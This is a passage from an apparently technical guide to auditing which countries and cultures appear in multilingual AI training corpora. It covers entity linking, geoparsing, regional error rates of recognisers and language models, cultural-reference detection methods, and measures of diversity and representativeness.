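| Hausa, Luganda | MasakhaNER | 26% |
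| Dholuo | MasakhaNER | 22% |
| Amharic | MasakhaNER | 10% |

Faisal and colleagues describe the denominator in two different ways, so small gaps between languages mean little. The large gap between the two collections probably has several causes. Most of the African languages were missing from the training text of mGENRE's underlying model. The kind of text may also matter, since a long news sentence with several names gives the two versions more places to differ.

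The maps changed much less than the links. The two versions agreed on only 30% of first choices in Swahili, but the share of entities from the main Swahili-speaking countries was 15.3% with marked names and 16.9% without. Both versions ranked the same country first in nine of the ten African languages, all except Amharic. The maps can match even when the links differ because different links can lead to the same country, as when one version links to a Kenyan politician and the other to Nairobi.

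This agreement suggests the shortcut is good enough for a rough map, but it doesn't prove that either map is right, because both versions use the same linker and knowledge base and so share any bias in them. The results were less encouraging when Faisal and colleagues ran the shortcut on English news sentences and their translations, which should produce the same entries. The first choices matched in 19.91% of cases for Romanian, the best of 14 languages, and in 1.47% for Inuktitut. Countries, cities and regions were linked less consistently than people. Across all 14 languages, mGENRE linked 666 of these places consistently, while 7,379 appeared only in the results for the English sentences.

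If the software can find different places in the same story depending on the language it is written in, a difference between the places found in the Tamil and English parts of a corpus may come from the software. Comparisons within one language are safer.

### Geoparsing and counting country names

A geoparser marks only the place names in a text, searches for each in a gazetteer (a database of places with their coordinates), and chooses among the matches. The usual gazetteer is GeoNames, which covers more than 11 million places, including countries, regions, counties and cities. It has entries for "Alexandria" in Egypt, Virginia and elsewhere. Older geoparsers use fixed rules, such as choosing the place with the largest population. Newer ones also use the surrounding words, so a mention of Cairo in the same paragraph favors the Alexandria in Egypt.

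*Mordecai 3* (Halterman, 2023) is an open-source geoparser that replaces an earlier, widely used version. It ranks the candidate locations for each place name with a neural network trained on existing datasets and several thousand newly labelled examples. It also links events to the places where they happened, which helps when a report from Geneva describes fighting in Sudan.

A geoparser gives finer detail than the Wikidata method but ignores people and organisations. The Wikidata method counts an article about a Kenyan runner towards Kenya even if the article names no place, whereas a geoparser doesn't count it towards any country. A geoparser suits questions about the places a corpus describes, while the Wikidata method suits broader questions about whose public life the corpus covers.

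Searching for country names takes the least computation. An auditor lists each country's names and adjectives, such as "Kenya" and "Kenyan", in every language of the corpus, and counts the matches. This method needs no trained model, can run on billions of documents, and can be repeated exactly. But it mistakes the American state of Georgia and people called Jordan for countries, and it misses articles about Nairobi or Mombasa that never use the word "Kenya". People writing for readers at home have little reason to name their own country, so the method tends to miss domestic text and pick up foreign news. For example, an Ohio newspaper may print "China" more often than "United States". Adding large cities to the list helps, but it also adds more ambiguous names.

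Repeated text can easily inflate all of these counts. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined the countries in several collections of image captions and found that the United States ranked first in four. In a fifth, CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.24% of the captions that could be matched to a country, ahead of the United States with 9.99%, even though Iceland has only about 400,000 people. The likely cause is either a few repeated websites or a block of near-identical captions, but the audit doesn't establish which. Counting each place only once per document and limiting the count from each website would reduce this kind of error.

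### Geoparsing with language models

Researchers usually count a geoparser's answer as correct if it is within 161 kilometers (100 miles) of the right place. This standard can miss errors that matter when counting mentions by country. Brazzaville and Kinshasa face each other across the Congo River, so a program could confuse them every time and its answers would still count as correct, even though it assigned every mention of either city to the wrong country. Country-level accuracy is the better measure where a study reports it.

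Language models have improved on earlier systems by the usual standard. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) reports that a version of Meta's Llama 2, fine-tuned for the task, correctly located 90% of the place names in the GeoCorpora test set. It cautions that such results come largely from short, modern texts.

The most useful evidence on regional differences comes from *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2026). They tested recognisers on 467 English documents about humanitarian crises, containing about 8,000 place names. They counted a name only when the text used it to refer to a place, so "Buenos Aires" counts but "Argentina" in "the Ambassador of Argentina" doesn't. The table shows the share of each continent's place names that each program missed.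 spaCy is a free language-processing library, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 are OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

| Recogniser | Asia | Africa | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, medium model | 28% | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| spaCy, larger transformer model | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 9% | 9% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, listing the places | 15% | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5, copying the text with places marked | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

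The medium spaCy model was about four times as likely to miss an African place as a European one. GPT-5 nearly removed the difference. It had to copy out the whole text in its answer, which probably helped by making names harder to skip but also led to more false alarms.

These miss rates may be slightly too low for every system. Annotators improved the answer key by comparing it with the output of GPT-4o and the larger spaCy model, so a place that all the programs and the original annotators overlooked would still be missing from the key.

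Recognising a place name was easier than finding it on the map. Cafferata and colleagues built a second program in which a language model searches GeoNames, reads the context and picks an entry. On a sample of 969 place names, its error rate was 24% in Asia, 25% in Africa, 6% in the Americas and zero in Europe. An older rule-based program did worse in every region, with error rates of 43% in Asia, 34% in Africa, 44% in the Americas and 58% in Europe. The language model's remaining errors were mostly in Africa and Asia. The European figures mean little, because Europe accounted for less than 2% of the places in the full collection, which suggests fewer than 20 in the sample, but the gap between the Americas and Africa is harder to dismiss.

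The older program placed "central Mediterranean" in the Philippines because GeoNames lists "central" as another name for the city of Davao. It placed "Dar-fur" in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, apparently because of the first three letters. The language model located the Mediterranean correctly but chose North Darfur for Darfur, an error that would not affect a count by country.

Models aren't always worse at locating places in poorer countries. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) tested a fine-tuned model on descriptions that locate a site by its position relative to other places. For Spanish descriptions from Mexico, the model placed 75.82% within 10 kilometers of the correct location, compared with 29% for an older tool. It did worse in the United States, where the training records were thinly spread over a large area.

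Having one of these models copy out billions of documents would be extremely expensive, which limits their use in an audit. A practical compromise is to run a cheap recogniser on the whole corpus and a strong language model, with some checking by hand, on a random sample. Comparing the two sets of results on the sample shows how many mentions of places in each country the cheap recogniser misses.

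### Errors that vary by country

Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Geoparsing* that published tests had been too optimistic, partly because they measured overall performance and ignored the geographic distribution of errors. Errors can occur at each step of geoparsing.

Recognisers learn mostly from American and British news. Shan, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?*, collected 1,075 English news articles from other parts of the world, had annotators mark the names, and tested five popular recognisers on them. The F1 scores below combine precision (the share of names marked by the program that are right) and recall (the share of true names that the program finds) on a scale from 0 to 100. The first column shows the score on the usual test set of American or British news.

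| Recogniser | Usual test | Asia | Africa | Latin America | Middle East | Indigenous Oceania and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, small | 84.5 | 60.1 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 57.1 | 41.9 |
| spaCy, transformer | 91.7 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 67.6 |
| CoreNLP | 89.3 | 72.7 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 60.9 |
| Flair, large | 91.7 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 85.1 | 80.8 |
| Stanza with RoBERTa | 92.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 76.1 |
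| Stanza, retrained with worldwide news | 92.0 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 87.3 |

The spaCy models were tested on a different test set and with finer categories than the others, so the table is better for comparing regions than for choosing software. Every standard recogniser did worst on Indigenous news, where the small spaCy model's score fell by half.

Unfamiliar words caused many of the errors. One recogniser marked Garma, a festival of Indigenous people in northern Australia, as a place, but labelled the sentence correctly when Shan and colleagues replaced "Garma" with "Thanksgiving". Another labelled Ras Dashen, the highest mountain in Ethiopia, as a building or similar facility, though its training data labelled Mount Everest as a place. The recognisers also split names such as Yoon Suk-yeol, because most names in their training data had one first name and one last name.

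Retraining on worldwide news removed most of the gap and lowered the score on the usual test by only half a point. Matching the region of the new text mattered more than adding more of it. Adding a modest amount of Asian news raised the score on Asian text to 90.4, while adding a larger amount from all the other regions raised it only to 88.5.

Recognition errors affect some methods of geographic counting more than others. On worldwide news, CoreNLP's score fell from 91 to 80 for places and from 86 to 59 for organisations. A geoparser is therefore less affected than the Wikidata method, which also needs people and organisations. The scores are based on where an article comes from, not which places it mentions. A Ghanaian article may name both London and Kumasi, and the recogniser may find one more easily than the other.

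Linking adds further errors. *Where on Earth Do Users Say They Are?* (Masis and O'Connor, 2024) tests three programs that work out locations from what Twitter users wrote in their profiles. Carmen 2.0 uses rules and a list of aliases. NameGeo compares the user's wording with official place names, and UserGeo compares it with the many ways other users have written them. The scores are again F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

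| Country | Carmen 2.0 | NameGeo | UserGeo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Thailand | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| United States | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Nigeria | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Turkey | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| India | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The best program for one country can be poor for another, and a country's wealth doesn't predict how it ranks. Nigeria scores higher than the United States with all three programs. Japan's score is nearly twice as high with UserGeo as with NameGeo, probably because many users there write in Japanese. NameGeo placed the Japanese spelling of Iwaki, a city in Fukushima, in the Chinese province of Yunnan.

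Profile entries are short and contain many jokes, so the scores don't apply to running text. The test also checked each answer against the place the person tweeted from, which may differ from the place in their profile. Singapore's low scores may be partly due to visitors who listed their home town.

A program can only link a name to an entry that exists in its knowledge base. If a local councillor in Kisumu has no Wikidata entry, the linker will either drop the name or match it to someone better known, perhaps in another country. Faisal and colleagues suspect that Wikidata is biased toward Western countries, as Wikipedia is, which would make text in smaller languages look less local than it is, but they didn't measure this. Cafferata and colleagues say the same of GeoNames, and its gaps limit their language model however well it uses the context.

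### Correcting for missed mentions

When recall differs between countries, each country's share of the mentions comes out wrong. If a program missed the same fraction of mentions everywhere, the totals would be too low but the shares would be right. In the illustration below, a corpus has 1,000 mentions of two countries, with recalls of 0.64 and 0.91. These numbers are UserGeo's F1 scores for Thailand and Turkey, used only to give the gap a plausible size.

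| | Country A | Country B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mentions | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Recall | 0.64 | 0.91 | |
| Mentions found | 128 | 728 | 15% |
| Mentions found, divided by recall | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Suppose a text mentions place A 200 times and place B 800 times, so A has 20% of the mentions. If the program has a recall of 0.64 for A and 0.91 for B, it finds 200 × 0.64 = 128 mentions of A and 800 × 0.91 = 728 of B. A's share then appears to be 128 of 856, or 15%. Dividing each count by its recall restores the true counts and the 20% share.

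The auditor has to estimate recall by marking every mention in a random sample of the same corpus and checking how many the program found. The precision of this estimate depends heavily on how many mentions the sample contains. If it contains 50 mentions of A and the program found 32, recall is 0.64 with a margin of about 0.13 either way, and A's corrected share could be anywhere from 17% to 24%. With 500 mentions, the range narrows to between 19% and 21%. Few samples contain that many mentions of a small country such as Malawi, so it is often better to estimate recall for the whole region and report that the estimate is regional.

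Dividing by recall also assumes that missed mentions aren't counted for another place. If the program assigns all 72 missed mentions of A to B, as when it places the Egyptian Alexandria in Virginia, B's count rises to 800. Dividing by recall then gives 200 for A and 879 for B, so A's share is 18.5%. To fix this, the auditor has to record which place the program assigned each missed mention to. Subtracting the 72 from B's count before dividing brings A's share back to 20%.

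False alarms inflate the count, so auditors need to multiply it by precision before dividing by recall. These errors can matter more than missed mentions when a region is rare in the corpus. In the crisis documents of Cafferata and colleagues, 73% of the European places that GPT-5 marked were wrong, partly because the text mentions European institutions that are not the location of any event. Suppose such a collection has 1,000 true mentions, 20 of them European, and the program finds them all but adds 50 false European ones. Europe's share rises from 2% to nearly 7%. The same 50 errors would hardly change Europe's share in a corpus of European news, so auditors have to measure precision on their own corpus.

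## Detecting cultural references in text

People, places and organisations make up only part of the culture in a text. Here is a made-up passage from an Egyptian cooking blog, translated from Arabic:

> On Fridays my grandmother cooked koshari for the whole street. A guest refused the second plate twice and took it the third time, and nobody left without saying "bless your hands".

Named-entity recognition software would find at most a date here, but an Egyptian reader would recognise a dish, a rule of hospitality and a customary way of thanking the cook. Counting names misses much of the writing about everyday life, because the words for dishes and garments are mostly common nouns and many customs and norms have no name.

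Researchers have four main ways to find cultural references. They can search for items on a list, have a language model extract items from each text, have a model label each document as a whole, or group documents into topics and label the topics.

### Lists of cultural entities

The simplest method is to count how often a text mentions dishes, garments and other items from a list sorted by culture. Most of the work is in making the list. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called CAMeL, which has 20,368 Arab and Western entities in Arabic, covering people's names, food, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, places of worship and sports clubs.

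They began with Wikidata, choosing classes such as "food" and "city" and taking every entry that had an Arabic label. This worked well for cities, authors and clubs, which also had a country or nationality attached, but it found fewer items of the other types. To find more, they searched the Arabic part of Common Crawl for phrases that usually come just before such an item, such as "sister named" before a woman's name. They wrote 5 to 10 phrases for each type and collected up to two words after every match. Because the phrases were short and general, they matched many items but also a lot of junk. Each type yielded between 5,000 and 10,000 different extractions.

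Two native Arabic-speaking students then labeled each extraction as Arab, Western, other foreign, not specific to a culture, or not an entity. A jellabiya, a traditional robe, counts as Arab and a hoodie as Western. The students' agreement was 0.927 by Cohen's kappa, which is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of items on which two people agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

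Each annotator sorted about 1,000 extractions an hour at $18 an hour, so 10,000 extractions cost about $180 per annotator. Once the extractions are sorted, searching a corpus costs little, needs no language model, and gives the same result every time.

But the make-up of CAMeL's entity list can distort the count. About 9,500 of its entities are North American cities, and only about 1,000 are cities in the Arab world. This is part of why a count of the different entities in a corpus would put the West ahead. Many Arabic names are also ordinary words (Karim means "generous" and Jamila means "beautiful"), and Arabic has no capital letters to set them apart. CAMeL's labels also don't distinguish Egyptian items from Moroccan ones, and the list doesn't include customs or norms.

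Naous and colleagues compared six Arabic training corpora by training a simple model of word sequences on each, instead of using raw counts. They tested how well each model filled gaps in Arabic tweets with Arab rather than Western items, and concluded that Wikipedia, a common source of training text, may not be the best one for this purpose.

### Extracting items with a language model

A language model can find items that nobody has listed in advance. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to extract references to food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport from a text and record how specific each one is. For food, the levels are a specific dish (Kung Pao chicken), a type of dish (stir-fry), an ingredient (onion) and a class of ingredient (vegetable).

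The program then searches Wikidata for each item, using labels and alternative names in the text's language, with English as a fallback. Because a name can match several entries ("lemon" matches both a fruit and a film), the program follows each entry's "instance of", "subclass of" and "part of" links upwards and keeps the entry if any chain reaches a suitable category, such as food. It outputs a table of each item's Wikidata identifier, level of detail and country of origin, or the nationality of the author or performer. Identifiers are the same in every language, so Zhao and colleagues could compare 13 languages without translating anything. They designed the program for concrete items, so it does not cover values and norms.

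*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of culture by sorting items into categories instead of matching them to Wikidata. It used GPT-4 to extract culture-specific items from 540 machine-written stories set in India. The categories include food, clothing, kinship, social practices, social norms and expressions. Stories averaged 46 to 87 items each, depending on which model wrote them. The prompts asked for about 1,000 words, so that is roughly one item every 11 to 22 words, which suggests a broad definition of an item.

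Counting cultural items doesn't show whether the text uses them correctly. In other machine-written stories, Indian reviewers found a wedding guest wearing a mundavalya, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear, and a "phuphaji" (an uncle by marriage) introduced as an aunt. Both would count as Indian cultural content. In the 540 stories, annotators from across India judged between 4.5% and 11.4% of the items to be misrepresented, depending on the model.

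Both tools were built for text written by models and are harder to run on a corpus. Researchers who prompt a model already know the topic and intended country of each text it writes, but someone auditing web pages doesn't. The auditor would have to run a separate extraction for every topic on every page, or write one broad extraction prompt and test it from scratch.

Generated text also tends to name famous things, which are easy to match to Wikidata entries. In one test about books and the United States, *To Kill a Mockingbird* appeared in 499 of 500 responses. Wikidata's gaps matter more for web pages, which may mention obscure things such as a bread that only one village bakes. Country of origin can also mislead, because a blog post about a São Paulo family's weekly pizza would count towards Italy.

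Comparisons between languages need the same care here as they do in counts of place names. Bhagat and colleagues found more cultural items in English stories than in stories written in Indian languages with less digital text. The Indian-language stories may really have contained fewer, but the result would look the same if GPT-4 missed more items in those languages.

Processing time is the largest obstacle to using a language model to detect cultural references. At ten documents a second, processing the 7.18 billion documents in CulturaX once would take almost 23 years. Auditors therefore have to work on a sample or use a faster program to choose which documents the language model processes.

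### Filtering for relevance

In *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) used such a filter on 720,000 English comments from TikTok posts tagged as being about culture shock or cultural differences. They labelled 280 examples by hand and used them to train DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise comments relevant to culture. The model classified 79% of 100 other comments correctly, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

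Shi and colleagues then used Meta's Llama 2 to extract fields from each comment that passed, such as the cultural group, the setting, the people involved and what they do. Its output was correct 82% of the time. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and discarded groups with fewer than five, which left about 12,000 descriptions of customs and behaviour. These include customs that a list of entities would miss, such as not tipping in Japan.

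On an ordinary corpus, where fewer documents describe customs, far more of the text the same filter passes would be irrelevant. Suppose 50 of 1,000 web pages describe customs, and the filter classifies 79% of both kinds of page correctly. It passes about 40 of the 50 relevant pages and about 200 of the 950 others, so five sixths of what it passes is irrelevant. The expensive model still has about three quarters fewer pages to process. The greater danger is that the filter discards more relevant pages from some countries than from others. A filter trained on culture-shock comments might also miss the koshari passage, because its writer treats the custom as normal.

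### Labelling whole documents

Sahu and colleagues had a language model, Cohere's Command A, read each document and assign it one culture label and one location. For pretraining data the model read the whole text, and for post-training data it read only the user's side. The possible culture labels are AlKhamissi and colleagues' four categories (knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias), general culture, no culture, and unspecified. The instructions to the model include these examples:

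| Prompt | Culture label |
|---|---|
| Identify an unusual public practice in the Netherlands | Knowledge |
| Suggest a suitable gift for a wedding in Egypt | Dynamics |
| Add up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees | General culture |
| Describe Mount Everest | No culture |
| Talk in Korean | No culture |

Some of these labels are debatable. Everest is sacred to Sherpas, for example, and a wedding gift involves knowledge of local customs as well as behaviour in a particular situation. The instructions for location are also narrow, since the model should name a country only if the prompt depends on local culture and label a purely factual question about a place "unknown". The location labels therefore can't replace a count of the places a corpus mentions.

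Labelling documents this way requires a model call for each one. Sahu and colleagues labelled 5.6 million texts, including 860,000 documents from CulturaX, about 0.01% of that corpus. They left out very long documents and aimed for 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, so percentages from this sample give small languages much more weight than they have in the full corpus.

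To check the labels, three native speakers of each language labelled prompts from a 100-prompt sample of the Aya Dataset. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The "model" columns compare Command A's labels with the majority label from the annotators.

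| Language | Culture, between people | Culture, model | Location, between people | Location, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| French | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Chinese, simplified | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Chinese, traditional | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

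The model's agreement with people ranges from 0.11 to 0.61 for culture and from 0.49 to 1.00 for location. Krippendorff's common rule of thumb is to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. Location meets the higher standard in every language except Korean, but culture falls below even the lower one in every language. Location labels are therefore far more reliable for an audit than labels for the kind of culture.

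However, the location score measures only whether a model can tell if a text has a location. A model that wrote "Jordan" instead of "Egypt" would still be scored as correct. The sample also consisted of short prompts. Choosing a single label for a web page is probably harder, because one page can mention a recipe, a wedding and an election.

Sahu and colleagues also tested the model on four sets of questions, each targeting one of the four categories. It chose the expected label for 91% of the knowledge questions, 100% for dynamics, 71% for preference and 68% for bias. These scores are much higher, but the examples in the model's instructions came from the same four sets, so the model had already been given similar questions.

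### Labelling topics within a locale

Al Ghussin and colleagues needed fewer labels because they labelled topics instead of documents. They worked on one locale at a time, such as Arabic in Egypt, so that the topics of large languages wouldn't crowd out those of small ones. They kept the 5,954 locales with at least 500 usable documents and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each.

A program called BGE-M3 turned each document into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar content have similar numbers. A second program, FASTopic, used the embeddings to find up to 200 topics in each locale and to estimate how much each document belongs to each topic. Merging near-duplicates left 801,344 topics, about 135 per locale.

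They then compared each topic with written descriptions of the 14 categories in their version of Liu and colleagues' taxonomy. If e(t) is the average embedding of a topic's documents and e(c) is the embedding of a category's description, the topic's share in that category is

p(c | t) = exp(cos(e(t), e(c)) / 0.05) / Σ exp(cos(e(t), e(c′)) / 0.05)

where cos measures how similar two embeddings are and the sum runs over all 14 categories. If one category's similarity is 0.05 higher than another's, its share is about 2.7 times as large.

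The result for a locale is its locale topic distribution, or LTD:

LTD = (1/N) Σ (DA)ᵢ

Here N is the number of documents, D is a table of each document's share in each topic, and A is a table of each topic's share in each category. Multiplying D by A gives each document's share in each category, and the formula averages these shares over all documents.

Suppose a locale has two documents, two topics (cooking and football) and three categories. The first document is 80% cooking and 20% football, and the second is 30% cooking and 70% football.

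| | Concepts | Norms | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking topic | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Football topic | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| First document | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Second document | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| LTD | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The first document's share in concepts is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.52. Averaging it with the second document's 0.32 gives a share of 0.42 for the locale.

The real shares are much more even than these. A topic's largest share averages 0.124, not far above the 0.071 that each category would get if all 14 were equal. Because the matches were so weak, a language model, Qwen2.5, reviewed nearly every topic, choosing one of the three closest categories or substituting a better one. It changed the main category for 7.1% of those topics.

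The whole process took roughly 340 hours of GPU time, about 270 of them for comparing topics with categories and for Qwen's review. That is modest for almost 30 million documents, because Qwen read only short topic descriptions.

The method has no category for text that isn't cultural, so every topic counts toward a cultural category. In the Chinese locale, for example, a topic about digital media and devices counts as artifacts. An LTD therefore shows how a locale's text divides among the categories but doesn't measure how much of it is about culture.

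Two people checked 100 topics, using each topic's most typical words and ten of its documents. Their initial agreement was low (kappa = 0.25), but after discussion they settled on a category for 85 topics. The embedding method had chosen the same category for 18.8% of these (16 topics), and Qwen's review raised this to 22.4% (19 topics). Picking categories at random would match about 7%. The labels carry some information, but most are wrong by this standard.

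### One passage labelled by each method

The table shows what each method would probably return for the koshari passage.

| Method | Likely result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition | Nothing, or a date | All the cultural content |
| Entity list | Koshari: Arab food | Egypt, the custom, the thanks |
| Extraction and Wikidata | Koshari: specific dish, origin Egypt | The custom, the thanks |
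| Extraction into categories | Koshari: food; refusing twice: social norm; "bless your hands": expression | The country |
| Whole-document label | Dynamics, with location Egypt or unknown | The individual items |
| Topic model for Arabic in Egypt | Mostly a cooking topic, labelled concepts | The custom, the thanks |

Extraction into categories gives the fullest account, and combining it with Wikidata would add the country. Labeling the whole document suits the custom but depends on the model inferring Egypt from a dish. The topic model would treat the passage much like any other page about food.

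### Bad tools and ambiguous questions

Much of the evidence suggests that agreement is low because the question has no single right answer, rather than because the tools are bad. People who labelled the Aya prompts agreed only weakly, as did the two who labelled topics, whereas CAMeL's annotators agreed almost perfectly. It is much easier to decide whether a hoodie is Western than whether a rule about second helpings is knowledge, a norm or a social setting.

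Requiring a single label makes this worse. Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted existing cultural benchmarks and allowed each one to have several categories. The two annotators' labels overlapped by only 0.43 on average (shared labels divided by all labels either person used), but in 89% of cases they had at least one category or broader branch in common.

The categories also come from attempts to organise research papers and tests, so it isn't surprising that web pages don't fit them neatly. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CULTUREMINE*, surveyed more than 375 papers on culture and language technology and found that dataset builders rely more on rough stand-ins for culture than on established social science frameworks. Clearer definitions might raise agreement, but they couldn't remove the overlap between categories.

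The tools still have faults. The topic labels failed on most of the 85 topics for which people had agreed on an answer. In traditional Chinese, Command A's agreement with the majority was well below the agreement between people.

In Arabic, French and Hindi, Command A agreed with the annotators' majority vote more closely than the annotators agreed with one another, but this doesn't show that it labels better than a person. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than any one annotator. A fairer test would compare the model with one annotator at a time.

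### Conclusions that survive labelling errors

An auditor who needs only a total can tolerate many wrong labels, provided the error rates are similar across the texts being compared. Suppose a tool labels 80% of cultural documents as cultural, along with 10% of the others. If 60% of the documents in a corpus are cultural, the tool reports 0.8 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 52%. If 10% are cultural, it reports 17%. The reported gap between the two corpora is 35 percentage points instead of 50, but the tool still ranks them correctly.

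Small differences between corpora are less reliable. Corpora with true cultural shares of 30% and 25% would come out at 31% and 27.5%. But if the tool wrongly labels 20% of the second corpus's non-cultural documents as cultural, perhaps because they are in another language, that corpus comes out at 35% and seems to have more cultural content than the first. The finding by Sahu and colleagues that post-training data has far less cultural content than web text probably holds because the gap is so large, but a difference of a few points between two languages could come from labeling errors.

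An auditor who knows the error rates from a hand-checked sample can correct the reported share by subtracting the false-positive rate, then dividing by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For the first corpus, this gives (52 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 60%. As with counts of places, the sample has to come from the text being measured.

Al Ghussin and colleagues tested their conclusions by scrambling the topic labels 1,000 times under each of several sets of assumptions. Each time, a topic kept its label with a probability of 22.4%, the rate at which labels had matched the annotators', and otherwise got another one. In every run, all 14 categories still had text from all 19 world regions. But a region needed only 50 documents in a category to count, and the smallest combination of region and category typically had hundreds of thousands, so almost any labels would have given this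 result. The test soundly supports a conclusion about the size of the web, but it is weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

Finer results were less stable. The ranking of five pairs of locales by how much their distributions differ stayed the same in at most 59% of the runs. Scrambling also assumes that errors are equally common in every locale. If the method regularly mistakes religious topics for social ones in Arabic but not in Spanish, the two languages will seem to differ, and this test won't show that the errors are the reason.

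For most audits, it makes sense to report location separately from culture and to merge the cultural categories into one, so that text is labeled either cultural or other. Anyone who needs the finer categories should allow several labels per document and check the labels by hand in each language. Location labels also need checking, because the published scores don't show that the model named the right country.

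## Turning counts into measures of diversity and representativeness

A corpus is even if countries have similar amounts of text, and representative if each country's share of the text matches its share of a chosen population, such as everyone who speaks the language. In the CulturaX sample that Sahu and colleagues labelled, 74.10% of the Portuguese cultural texts with a location were about Brazil and 10.66% were about Portugal. This split is very uneven, but making it more even would make it less representative. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so if the text were proportional to population, Brazil would have about 95% of the two countries' combined total instead of 87%.

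### Measures of evenness

The simplest measure is the number of absent countries, those with no mentions or fewer than some threshold. Faisal and colleagues prefer it to more complex indices because anyone can interpret it. However, it depends heavily on the size of the dataset. A country that gets one mention in every thousand has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500 mentions, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from a sample of 5,000. Auditors who compare datasets this way should draw samples of equal size from each.

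The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, runs from 0 when all countries have the same share to almost 1 when one country has everything. It comes from the Lorenz curve L(x), which gives the share of text that belongs to the fraction x of countries with the least text:

G = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ L(x) dx

For n countries with shares p₁ to pₙ, this is the same as adding up the differences between all pairs of countries, counting each pair twice, and dividing by 2n:

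G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n

Suppose four countries have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Three pairs differ by 0.6, so G = 3.6 / 8 = 0.45. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) applies the index to 6,654 people who recorded Pashto speech for a public dataset and gets 0.941, because a small group made most of the recordings.

The Gini index also depends on which countries are on the list. Adding four countries with no text to the example raises it from 0.45 to 0.73, although the text hasn't changed. The effective number of countries avoids this problem. It is the exponential of the entropy H:

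N = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In the example, H is 0.94 and N is 2.6, so the four countries are about as diverse as 2.6 countries of equal size. Countries with no text add nothing to the sum, so adding more of them to the list leaves N at 2.6.

None of these measures depends on which country has which share. If Spain and Mexico swapped shares in a Spanish corpus, all three results would stay the same.

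### Measures of representativeness

The in-country share is the percentage of a dataset's entities that belong to countries where its language is widely spoken. It shows whether a dataset is about its speakers' part of the world, but not how those entities are divided among the countries. Faisal and colleagues point out that an English dataset that mentions only Britain would have an in-country share of 100% but would represent Nigerian or Jamaican speakers poorly. A share of 100% is not a sensible target either, since people everywhere also write about other countries.

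An auditor can measure how well each country is represented by dividing its share of the text by its share of the speakers. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a ratio of 0.5 means the country's share of the text is half its share of the speakers.

Jensen-Shannon divergence combines the gaps for all countries into one number. If P is the distribution of text, Q is the distribution of speakers, and mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, then

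D(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no country in common. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, so a distance of 0.3 is a divergence of 0.09. Published figures are easy to misread because "JSD" can stand for either measure. Al Ghussin and colleagues use it for the distance.

### Spanish text and Spanish speakers

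Published figures for the Spanish texts in the same CulturaX sample illustrate these measures. The speaker numbers below come from a 2024 report by the Instituto Cervantes, the Spanish state's language institute, as given in Panamá América's *Estados Unidos es ya el segundo país con más hablantes de español*. The fourth column divides each number by the report's worldwide total of about 600 million speakers.

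| Country | Share of text | Speakers | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 31.54% | 48 million | 8.0% | 3.9 |
| Mexico | 13.48% | 132 million | 22.0% | 0.61 |
| Argentina | 12.53% | 47 million | 7.8% | 1.6 |
| Colombia | 4.45% | 52.6 million | 8.8% | 0.51 |
| Chile | 3.96% | 20 million | 3.3% | 1.2 |

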